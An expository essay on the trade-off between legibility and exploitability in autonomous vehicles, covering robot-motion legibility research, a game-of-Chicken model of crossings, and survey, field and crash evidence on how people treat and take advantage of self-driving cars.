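# Legibility versus exploitability in autonomous systems

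## Four properties that are easily confused: legible, predictable, published and cautious

Designers of autonomous systems, meaning machines and programs that choose their own actions among people, face a trade-off between legibility and exploitability. The better people know what such a system will do, the more easily they can trust it and keep out of its way, but also the more easily they can take advantage of it. The problem arises, for example, when a driverless car approaches a crossing without a traffic light where a pedestrian is waiting, and only one of them can go first.

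The pedestrian might know what the car will do for several reasons. The car may already be slowing. The pedestrian may have met hundreds of these cars and learned how they behave. The maker may have published the rule on its website. Or the pedestrian may believe that driverless cars stop for anything that moves. These reasons reflect four separate properties, although people casually call them all predictability. A car can have any one of them without the rest, and they don't all expose it to abuse in the same way.

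### From movement to goal, and from goal to movement

The distinction between legible and predictable comes from robotics. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from the movement. Predictable motion is motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The paper objected to a habit in the field of treating legibility as a by-product of predictability, on the assumption that a robot's intentions will be clear if it moves as people expect.

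Their example is a robot arm reaching for one of two objects that stand close together on a table. If the goal is the right-hand object and the arm reaches straight for it, the motion is what anyone who knew the goal would expect. But for the first part of the reach, the arm could also be heading for the left-hand object. If the hand swings out to the right first, an onlooker can tell the goal much sooner, but the path is no longer the one people would have expected.

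Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, write the two inferences in symbols. Let S be the hand's starting point, Q the point it has reached so far and G its goal. Someone watching legible motion infers the goal from a snippet of the path, I_L(S→Q) = G, and the motion is more legible if a shorter snippet is enough. Someone who already knows the goal infers the whole path, I_P(G) = S→G, and the motion is more predictable if the real path matches the inferred one more closely.

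To get numbers that a robot can compute, they assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost C, for instance its length, and the predictability score is exp(−C), which drops off fast as a path becomes more wasteful. Legibility takes one more step. For each object the hand might be after, the observer compares the cost of getting there by way of the path seen so far with the cost of going there directly:

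P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(x) is the lowest cost of any path from x to G. If some goals are more likely than others, the result for each goal is multiplied by its prior probability. The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability the observer gives to the true goal. Early moments get more weight because that is when the observer needs the information.

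A made-up example shows how a movement can become more legible but less predictable. Suppose cost is plain distance and the hand starts 2 units from each of two objects. Halfway along a straight reach for the right-hand object, the hand has travelled 1 unit and is 1 unit from that object and 2 units from the left-hand one. The formula gives a probability of about 73 percent that the right-hand object is the target. If the hand instead swings outward, so that after 1.2 units it is 1.1 units from the right-hand object and 2.6 from the left-hand one, the probability rises to about 82 percent. But the whole path is then 2.3 units long instead of 2, so it is less expected under the assumption that the hand moves efficiently.

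Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 online participants videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot (HERB) and a human arm. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The straight path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The swung-out path did better on a score that rewards quick and correct guesses, 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would earn 2.5. Predictability and legibility therefore did conflict for real observers, though both effects were small.

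HERB was also an exception on predictability, since viewers found its swung-out path at least as expected as the straight one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so bulky that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the arm to move one joint at a time. There may be no common expectation for an unfamiliar machine to match, and this is probably also true of driverless cars in a city that has only just got them.

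In the two-object scene, every further bend away from the wrong object raises the legibility score, so a planner that maximizes only the score will exaggerate the path without limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how inefficient the path could be. They called the paths within the cap a "trust region", because the model of how people infer goals can be trusted only there. They then tested seven caps on 297 people. Legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then leveled off, but it did not clearly fall as they had expected. However, viewers of the most exaggerated path, with a cap of 320, had either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the results did not capture the confusing middle of the motion. A follow-up with 90 people had everyone judge at the halfway point. Confidence was higher at 40 than at 320, and at 320 people were more inclined to believe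 that the robot was heading for neither object.

At the street crossing, the car has two possible goals: to stop at the line or to drive through. A car that starts braking early is legible, because the pedestrian can tell within a second or two which goal it has. A car that stops thirty meters short of the line to show its intention has probably left the trust region, and the pedestrian may decide that it has broken down or is letting out a passenger. A car can also be predictable but illegible, for example when it slows to turn into a side street just before the crossing. Anyone who knew about the turn would expect the car to slow, but a pedestrian who doesn't know may think it is yielding.

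That last case depends on the word "correct" in the definition of legible, because a clear signal can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, put thirty people in front of virtual approaching cars, some of which carried an external display that signaled to pedestrians. People could tell from the braking alone whether a car was yielding. When the car carried a familiar display, they were more likely to cross whether or not it was yielding, and there were more collisions. Over the trials, they learned not to rely on the display alone.

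How much legibility helps depends on how ambiguous the scene is. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a colored cup, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the cup in 33 percent less time with the legible reach than with the predictable one. When the cups were far apart, the legible reach made no difference. The whole task did not get significantly faster, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess.

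The same experiment suggests that people confuse "legible" with "predictable" because, after working with a machine, they call whatever made it easy to work with predictable. Participants tended to rate the legible reach as the one they would have expected, and some wrongly remembered the straight reach as inefficient. A separate group of 16, who only pictured and compared the motions without making tea, picked the straight reach about 70 percent of the time.

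### Published rules and cautious defaults

A published rule is a rule of behavior that the maker has disclosed, so people can learn it without watching the system. If a maker announces that its cars give way to anyone standing within a meter of the curb, a pedestrian who has never seen one can know what will happen, even though the car may give no sign until it brakes.

Publishing a system's rules doesn't guarantee that people can predict what it will do in a particular case. A carmaker could announce that whenever a pedestrian hesitates at the curb, its cars will go first one time in twenty, at random. A pedestrian who had read the rule still couldn't tell whether the approaching car would go first.

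A cautious default concerns what the machine does, while the other three properties concern what people know about it. It is the action the machine takes when in doubt, chosen to avoid harm even if the machine is delayed or loses something as a result. A car that brakes hard because its sensors have picked up a drifting plastic bag is cautious, but it is also unpredictable, and the driver behind it has no idea what it is trying to do. A car that moves to the center of its lane and visibly speeds up as it nears a crossing is highly legible but incautious. Few pedestrians would expect this of a driverless car, and its maker is unlikely to publish such a policy.

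### The crossing as a game of Chicken

Writing the crossing down as a game helps show who gains from knowing what. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both crash. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applied the game to self-driving cars and pedestrians at crosswalks. The table below gives each side's loss in seconds, with the car's first and the pedestrian's second. It counts a crash as a loss of 100 seconds, which is far too low but keeps the arithmetic readable.

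| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 5 |
| **Car yields** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both yield, they stand and look at each other and each loses five seconds.

A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If the pedestrian goes, the car loses 100 by going and 5 by yielding, so its best reply is to yield. If the pedestrian yields, the car's best reply is to go. The pedestrian's best replies mirror the car's. There are therefore two outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Either the car goes and the pedestrian yields, or the pedestrian goes and the car yields. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium. Each side prefers the one in which it goes first, and nothing in the table favors either. Which one occurs depends on something outside the table, such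 as a traffic law, local custom, or what one side already knows about the other.

There is a third equilibrium, in which each side uses a mixed strategy, meaning it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the car goes with probability q, a pedestrian who steps out loses 100 × q seconds on average, and one who waits loses 5. The pedestrian has no reason to prefer either choice when these losses are equal, which happens at q = 5/100, the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a crash. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the car when the pedestrian goes with probability 5/100, and in this equilibrium each side goes one time in twenty.

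In the mixed equilibrium, both sides yield in about 90 percent of meetings, and both go and collide in one of every 400. Each side loses 5 seconds on average, no better than if it always yielded. Together they lose 10 seconds, compared with 5 in either of the other equilibria. If a crash is counted more realistically, as a loss of a million seconds, each side's probability of going falls to five in a million. The table also treats the meeting as a single instant, whereas a real car and pedestrian approach step by step and can change their minds. A variant called Sequential Chicken takes this into account.

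In a mixed equilibrium, each side's probability of going depends on the other side's payoffs, which is counterintuitive and doesn't show in the symmetric table. A pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision than a car does. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash is raised to 10,000 and the car's stays at 100, the car goes one time in 2,000 in the new equilibrium, while the pedestrian still goes one time in twenty, and so goes more often despite having more to lose.

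Real players don't behave like this, so the mixed equilibrium works better as a benchmark than as a forecast. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six language models play a two-player game in which one player's prize for a certain move grows while that player's equilibrium probability of choosing it stays at one half. When the prize was largest, the models picked that move 95 to 99.7 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of human players did the same. None of the models could reliably carry out a set probability without a random-number tool. This part is easy for a car, because any computer can draw a random number.

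Randomizing aside, a player can gain by moving first or by commitment, which means being bound to a strategy that the others know before they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a landowner who wants the neighbor's plot and threatens to build a stinking sewage plant next door unless the neighbor sells. The threat isn't credible at first, because carrying it out would hurt the landowner as well. The landowner makes it credible, and ends up better off, by visibly giving up the option to back down if the neighbor refuses. To do this, the landowner signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if the landowner's lot doubles in size.

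If a car cannot yield at the crossing and the pedestrian knows this, the pedestrian's best reply is to wait, and the car loses nothing. Nobody should build such a car. The commitment also works only if the pedestrian knows about it beforehand, because a car secretly bound to drive on will eventually meet a pedestrian who steps out, and then both lose 100. Makers instead build software that brakes for a person in the way, which commits the car to the bottom row of the table. A pedestrian who knows about the software goes and loses nothing, while the car loses 5. Speeding up toward the crossing is also no credible threat to people who know that the car will brake.

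The maker needn't announce anything for this to happen. Reputation can have the same effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, provided that the game repeats and the reputation is worth more to its owner than the gain from acting against it once. A fleet of driverless taxis meets pedestrians all day. If every car in it runs the same software, whatever people learn from one car applies to the others, whereas at most a few friends know a human driver's habits.

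### What exploitability measures

Exploitability is how much others can gain at a machine's expense by choosing their best reply to its known behavior. The measure comes from research on games like poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) defines a strategy's exploitability as the payoff a fully rational opponent can get against it, minus the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played an equilibrium. If a strategy's exploitability is zero, even an opponent who knows it completely can't get more than the equilibrium payoff.

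Chicken doesn't fit this definition neatly, because its equilibria have different payoffs and so there is no single value to subtract. If a car always yields, the pedestrian's best reply is to go, without losing any time. Compared with the equilibrium in which the car goes first, the pedestrian gains 5 seconds and the car loses 5. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian gains 5 seconds and the car is no worse off, because it loses 5 on average there too. Compared with the equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first, neither gains or loses anything.

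To judge whether a pedestrian has exploited a car, we have to decide what the pedestrian was entitled to, and the obvious standard is the right of way. At a marked crosswalk where the law gives pedestrians priority, a pedestrian who steps out and makes a car stop is using that priority as the law intends. In the middle of a block where the car has priority, the same step delays the car and its passengers by five seconds and is usually called right-of-way bullying. The five-second figure measures only the opportunity, and finding out how many people use it requires observation.

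Legibility alone gives others little to exploit. A pedestrian who sees a car braking learns of a decision it has already made, but one who knows that the car yields by default can predict its response and make it yield by stepping out. A published rule can be exploited in the same way if it says the car will give way, but not if it says the car will hold its course.

Exploiting a strategy also carries a risk. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that a best reply can itself be highly exploitable if it rests on a wrong model of the opponent. A pedestrian who steps out because driverless cars always stop may have misjudged which car is driverless, or how quickly it can stop on a wet road. With the numbers in the table, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake is below 5 percent. If a collision is counted as a loss of a million seconds, the chance has to be below five in a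 million.

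## Whether people take advantage of a machine known to give way

In the Chicken table, a pedestrian who knows that a car will yield saves five seconds by stepping out. That leaves open how many people would try it with a real car. Millard-Ball, who was teaching environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued in 2016 that it would become normal. His argument comes down to five premises:

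1. A self-driving car gives way whenever it can.
2. People know this, or soon learn it.
3. They can tell which cars are driving themselves.
4. They gain by going first.
5. Nothing else deters them.

If all five hold, pedestrians can cross with impunity and the cars lose time, perhaps so much in a dense city center that people give up on cars and walk.

Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. Careful drivers benefit from this fear too, since pedestrians can't tell them from the others. A self-driving car doesn't drink or look at a phone, and its maker has programmed it to obey the law, so the main reason for waiting disappears. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he says that for the passenger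 this would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children." He expected cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. Self-driving cars might also cut in ahead of one another and rely on the car behind to brake.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models the argument as a game between a cyclist at a zebra crossing and an approaching vehicle. The cyclist gets 20 points for riding across while the vehicle stops and loses 500 for being hit. The cyclist yields to a human driver about 94 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, but always rides when facing a self-driving car. In a simulation of a million crossings, collisions fell as the share of self-driving cars rose, even though the cyclists had become bolder. This result follows from the model's assumptions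 that the car always stops and that the cyclist can recognize it, which still need to be checked on the road.

### How far the cars really give way

Even a perfectly cautious car can't yield to somebody who steps out too close to it. Millard-Ball allowed for this by adding the condition that speeds and sightlines leave enough room to brake. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour and braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, needs about 14 meters to stop on a dry road, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. It will therefore hit a pedestrian who walks out ten meters ahead.

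Robotaxis don't always stop even when they have room. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, published by Planetizen, reports that *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, failing to stop for him in one week at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If so, a pedestrian has to look determined to cross as well as step into the road. This is one man's experience on one street. However, *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that Waymo has since been trying to make its cars more assertive, so the premise that they always yield is probably becoming less true.

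Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, filmed a crossing without traffic lights near a hospital in an Italian city, where two slow driverless shuttles ran among ordinary traffic. For each meeting between a vehicle and a pedestrian, they calculated how many seconds remained before a collision if neither changed speed or direction, and classed anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. The more severe conflicts happened more often with human drivers, which the researchers attributed to the shuttles' cautious programming.

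### The freezing robot

A machine that avoids everybody can come to a standstill without anyone exploiting it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a name that dates to 2010 work by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause. When a robot has to cross a busy hall, its planning software predicts where each person might walk, treats the area around each prediction as forbidden, and looks for a path between these areas. The further ahead the software predicts, the less certain the predictions are and the larger the areas become. In a dense crowd, the forbidden areas soon block every way forward, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

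Trautman and Krause argued that even a robot with a perfect forecast of each person's separate path would freeze in a tight enough crowd, because people get through crowds by making room for one another, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles leaves that out. They proposed software that accounts for people moving aside a little as the robot moves forward. In later trials among real crowds, a planner that didn't account for this behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version.

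A robot can freeze in a crowd without anyone taking advantage of it, which complicates the evidence for Millard-Ball's conclusion that autonomous cars lose time. The people around a frozen robot may not know that it is waiting for them, and they gain nothing from the delay. An observer therefore can't tell from trip time alone whether a slow robotaxi in a crowded street is being bullied or has a planner that doesn't assume people will cooperate.

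Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, had a more social version of the worry. Pedestrians and drivers settle who goes first with glances, nods and small movements. In a January 2017 essay, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks warned that cars that couldn't take part in these exchanges might become social outcasts. On this view, people treat the cars badly because they find them annoying to share a street with, without needing to work out a best reply.

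Brooks also expected owners to use their cars antisocially. Millard-Ball gives a similar example, in which each of the 70,000 people leaving a Super Bowl tells their car to circle the block slowly until they come out. One car doing this would be a nuisance, but if all of them did it, the traffic would keep everyone from getting home.

### Learning the rule and recognizing the car

The first large survey to touch on exploitation was done before most people had seen a self-driving car. Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, questioned 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries for the tire maker Goodyear, and 60 percent of them said they didn't know enough about driverless cars. The researchers also held six focus groups of eight people each. One British participant expected drivers to take advantage of the cars: "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round."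 But another looked forward to being "overwhelmed by niceness" from cars that never tailgate or cut in, and a third thought that human drivers might start to behave better.

Drivers in the survey also reported how often they force their way in when two queues of traffic merge. About a quarter said sometimes, usually or always, and 64 percent of these were in the half of the sample more open to self-driving cars. If pushing in were unrelated to openness, the figure would be about 50 percent. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see the cars as easier to deal with than people. That is a guess about motive, because the openness scale measured attitudes such as trust in the technology, not plans to take advantage of it.

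InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a Texas driver named Rojas who learned from experience, without a published rule, that Waymos wait longer than people do at stop signs. "Even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first," she says. One driver's account can't show how common this is, but it does show that the learning step in Millard-Ball's argument happens.

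What people learn about automated cars depends on how the cars they meet behave. In a merging experiment described in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), everyone who noticed that some cars drove differently changed their own driving in response, but not all in the same direction. Some found the automated cars aggressive or thought they were trying to get ahead, and one called them "reckless" and the human-driven cars normal. One driver responded by speeding up and merging in front. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a driving simulator also accelerated and braked differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or reacted to what they did. Drivers seem to respond to how a car behaves at least as much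 as to the label "automated", so a reputation for giving way would probably fade if the cars stopped doing it.

Labeling a car as automated does affect how people judge another driver's aggression toward it. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, Liu, Zhai and Li (2022) showed 956 people a video filmed from inside a car while the car in front repeatedly braked without warning. They told some participants that the car they were watching from was automated and others that a person was driving it. When the questions asked about braking "toward this automated car" or "toward this human driver", people found the braking more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the target was automated. The difference vanished when the questions mentioned only the behavior of the car in front, although participants had been told the same thing beforehand. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated cars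 might need to blend in, and Volvo planned to leave its test cars unmarked for the same reason. A visible rack of sensors on the roof constantly reminds other drivers that a car is automated.

### Drivers who cut in

Early evidence on what drivers would do themselves came from questionnaires, several of which Liu summarized in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022). For *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020), Liu and three co-authors gave 495 Chinese and 503 South Korean drivers descriptions of eleven situations. In one, a slow car is holding up the driver in the middle of three lanes, and participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to overtake it on the right. Some participants read that the other car was automated, and the rest read that a person was driving it. Those told it was automated reported a greater intention to bully it.

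Dislike of the technology doesn't seem to explain the bullying, because people's general attitude toward automated cars was almost unrelated to their intention to bully them (correlation of −0.09). However, overtaking a slow car on the wrong side is closer to impatience than to bullying, and few participants can have had much experience of driving near an automated car.

Other surveys found little or no difference in how people treat automated and ordinary cars. When Li and Liu asked about nine everyday situations that call for courtesy or patience, people said they would be as polite to automated cars as to ordinary ones, and no more likely to be rude. A 2019 study by Wong, which Liu lists among the contrary evidence, found one difference: people were more likely to keep going in front of an automated car because they thought they had the right of way, and insisting on one's right of way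 is not bullying. Ma and Zhang found that people with an aggressive or moderate driving style intended to be more aggressive toward automated cars, while careful drivers intended no change.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues studied real driving rather than intentions in a 2022 field experiment. They used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls a machine that participants take to be automatic. Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps when pulling out in front of the supposedly automated car than in front of an ordinary one. They also left less distance behind them after overtaking it.

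*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes 25,906 nine-second recordings that Waymo's cars made of the traffic around them on public roads. Human drivers changed lanes into the space just ahead of the Waymo in 706 cases, and just ahead of another human-driven car nearby in 3,172. The median gap between the car cutting in and the car behind it was 7.58 meters in front of a Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of a human driver. Among cases in which the car behind was traveling at a similar speed, the gap was still smaller in front of a Waymo (7.51 meters against 9.25).

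The difference is clear on average, but the two groups overlap a lot. If we drew one cut-in at random from each group, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap only about 57 percent of the time. The most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps of less than 5 meters, made up a smaller share of cut-ins in front of Waymos (9.1 percent) than in front of human drivers (14.4 percent). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers think they can squeeze in anywhere because the Waymo will brake. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such tight gaps. But they measured the gap just as the other car crossed into the lane, when the Waymo would have had little time to react.

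The study offers two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car that gives way, or they may correctly feel safer in front of a car that brakes smoothly. The recordings don't show what drivers intended, so they can't distinguish between the two. Waymo's cars also keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may attract drivers who would otherwise have found no room.

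The comparison has other weaknesses. Alhuraish and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the car cutting in was usually the faster one, which matters because a faster car pulls away after it has cut in. Their counts also don't show that people cut in front of Waymos more often, since each recording contains one Waymo and any number of other cars. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so the recordings were made when far fewer people had driven near a robotaxi. Drivers may have become bolder or more respectful since.

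If drivers do exploit automated cars deliberately, the delays could reach people far behind them. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, modeled a driver who is certain that an automated car will brake, and so sees almost no risk in cutting in, but who expects a human driver to hold position. This driver will enter some gaps in front of an automated car that they would not enter in front of a human-driven one. Song calls this range of gaps the exploitation window. When Song added these cut-ins to a model of traffic flow, they set off jams with no visible cause and lowered the capacity of the road.

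The effect was worst when about 45 percent of the vehicles were automated. It peaks somewhere in the middle because this kind of cut-in needs a human driver to cut in on an automated car. If a share *p* of the vehicles is automated, the probability that a random pair has one of each is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. The model gives no estimate of how many drivers think this way, because it assumes that they all do.

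### Pedestrians, pranks and blockades

Millard-Ball's argument is mainly about people on foot, and for them the evidence is thinner. The most detailed early source is Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. They analyzed about 23 hours of video from small driverless shuttles that ran at 7 to 14 kilometers an hour in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, in 2015 and 2016. They sorted 516 encounters by what the other person did:

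| What the other person did | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 225 |
| Crossed in front of it | 186 |
| Changed path | 63 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 37 |
| "Tested" it | 5 |

In one of the five cases where pedestrians tested the shuttle, a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached. In two others, middle-aged men jumped in front of it to see if it would stop. In the fourth, two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and in the last, a man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board. At zebra crossings in Trikala, nine people stopped for the shuttle although they had priority. Madigan and colleagues would have expected about three if the type of road made no difference. They also counted 14 near misses, but most involved people who hadn't noticed the shuttle or were using a crossing in the usual way.

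Five tests in 516 encounters is about one in a hundred. At that rate, a robotaxi in a busy city, which may have hundreds of such encounters a day, would be tested several times daily. The shuttles' novelty could have raised or lowered the figure, because people may play tricks on a new machine and later lose interest, or be wary at first and take advantage once they trust it. Most of the people in the videos had probably met a shuttle only once or twice, as Madigan and colleagues point out, so the study can't show whether people learn to exploit one.

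Later shuttle trials in Norway had more trouble. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, saw other road users overtake the shuttles dangerously or fail to give way to them. They also saw the shuttles stop abruptly for no obvious reason, which could explain some of the overtaking. No one seems to have published a count of how often people jaywalk in front of robotaxis compared with ordinary cars, which is the measurement most needed to test Millard-Ball's prediction.

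The premise that nothing else deters people looks weakest for pedestrians. In the survey by Tennant and colleagues, 73 percent of drivers feared that a self-driving car could malfunction. For a pedestrian, even a tiny chance of a malfunction would outweigh saving five seconds. The law can also deter people. When Michieli and Badia added a guaranteed fine for crossing out of turn to their game and gave the car the right to pass, the cyclist yielded and the car went in the only remaining equilibrium.

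Some people stop the cars for reasons other than crossing the road. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District cheered as men climbed on a Waymo just before 2 a.m. one night around the start of September 2025, and that three of the cars were stalled at one point. *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) describes people harassing passengers inside robotaxis. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the paper that some people will take advantage wherever there is no driver, and that self-driving cars may also attract anger at technology in general.

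Researchers had seen milder versions earlier, when they drove cars disguised as driverless on public roads. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) calls this "griefing", a term from online gaming for spoiling the game for others on purpose. Millard-Ball's premise about gains doesn't cover these cases, because nobody saves any time. But these cases depend on the same cautious default, since a car that won't push past a person can't leave when people surround it.

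### Bullying, or a fair claim to the street

Unlike many of these researchers, Millard-Ball doesn't treat the exploitation of cautious cars as a risk to be managed. He told the editor Paul Hansen that he likes self-driving cars insofar as they make cities better for walking and cycling. If cars have to crawl wherever people walk, more people will walk, and the city center will become a better place to walk. Hansen concludes that robotaxis may do well commercially in suburbs but will lose the right of way to pedestrians in places like Manhattan.

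The argument that pedestrians are only using their legal priority is strongest at marked crosswalks. Madigan and colleagues cite a 1998 Swedish study in which drivers gave way at zebra crossings in only 5 percent of the situations where a pedestrian was present. If human drivers ignore pedestrians' priority that often, a person who steps out in front of a car that reliably gives way is using a right the law already granted, and a car maker that complains about the delay is objecting to what the law requires.

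Going first because the car will yield is harder to defend in the middle of a block, where the car has priority, or at the stop sign where Rojas goes out of turn. Defenders of the cars can say that the rules of the road are an agreement, and that people who break them whenever the other side is too careful to object are taking unfair advantage. Defenders of pedestrians can answer that the agreement was never fair, because drivers got much of their priority from people's fear of being hit. The Chicken table doesn't settle this, since one side loses five seconds whichever goes first. The losses are no longer equal when a crossing holds up a bus full of people, or when a single car makes a crowd wait.

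Whether pedestrians take advantage of cars that yield will also depend partly on what cities build. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the futures that Millard-Ball considers possible. A city could give its center to pedestrians and make cars drop passengers at the edge. It could instead use fences and tickets to keep pedestrians out of traffic, and hold them liable for collisions they cause by breaking the law. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait. That would undercut his hope for better streets, since he thinks designing streets around pedestrians makes sense only if most cars drive themselves.

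## What predictable behavior is worth for safety and trust

If people take advantage of cars that reliably give way, a manufacturer might be tempted to make its cars less predictable. That would put others at risk, including the driver behind, who has a second or two to react when the car brakes. A cautious car doesn't help this driver unless it also brakes when and where people expect.

A cautious action can be unsafe when other drivers don't expect it, as a crash near San Francisco in October 2025 shows. According to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 meters past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it over the next two minutes. Then an SUV trying to do the same collided with a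 pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain. Stopping was a cautious default, but few drivers joining a freeway expect to find a stopped car in their lane.

Predictability alone doesn't make a system safe. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, braked when another vehicle threw a woman into its path in San Francisco. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. Pulling over and standing still are reasonable defaults after most crashes, but each was wrong in its case, no matter how predictable it was.

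### Collisions from behind

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) reviews early studies which found that rear-end collisions were the most common type of crash for self-driving cars, and that the cars were more vulnerable to being hit from behind in autonomous mode than with a person driving. But such comparisons are hard to make fairly because California required companies to report test-car crashes with any amount of damage, while human drivers typically had to report only damage above $1,000 and often didn't report even that.

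In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, tried to make companies' crash reports comparable with police-reported crashes. They read each report from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They then compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

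| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Vehicle behind ran into it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes the interval just includes no difference. Waymos rear-ended another vehicle only twice. The Waymo was therefore the car in front in 13 of 15 rear-end crashes, which can look like a weakness if we count only the types of crash and ignore the miles driven. The comparison isn't perfect, because the human figures cover whole urban areas and Waymo served only parts of them.

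More recent figures are consistent with this. Waymo reports 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, against 169 expected from human drivers covering the same distance in those cities. That is a 48 percent reduction, compared with 82 percent for all injury crashes and 96 percent for those at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo doesn't separate the crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind.

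Few mileage figures exist for other companies, so Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the roles that cars played in crashes, using reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. In rear-end crashes with at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human-driven cars the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one striking car and one struck car.

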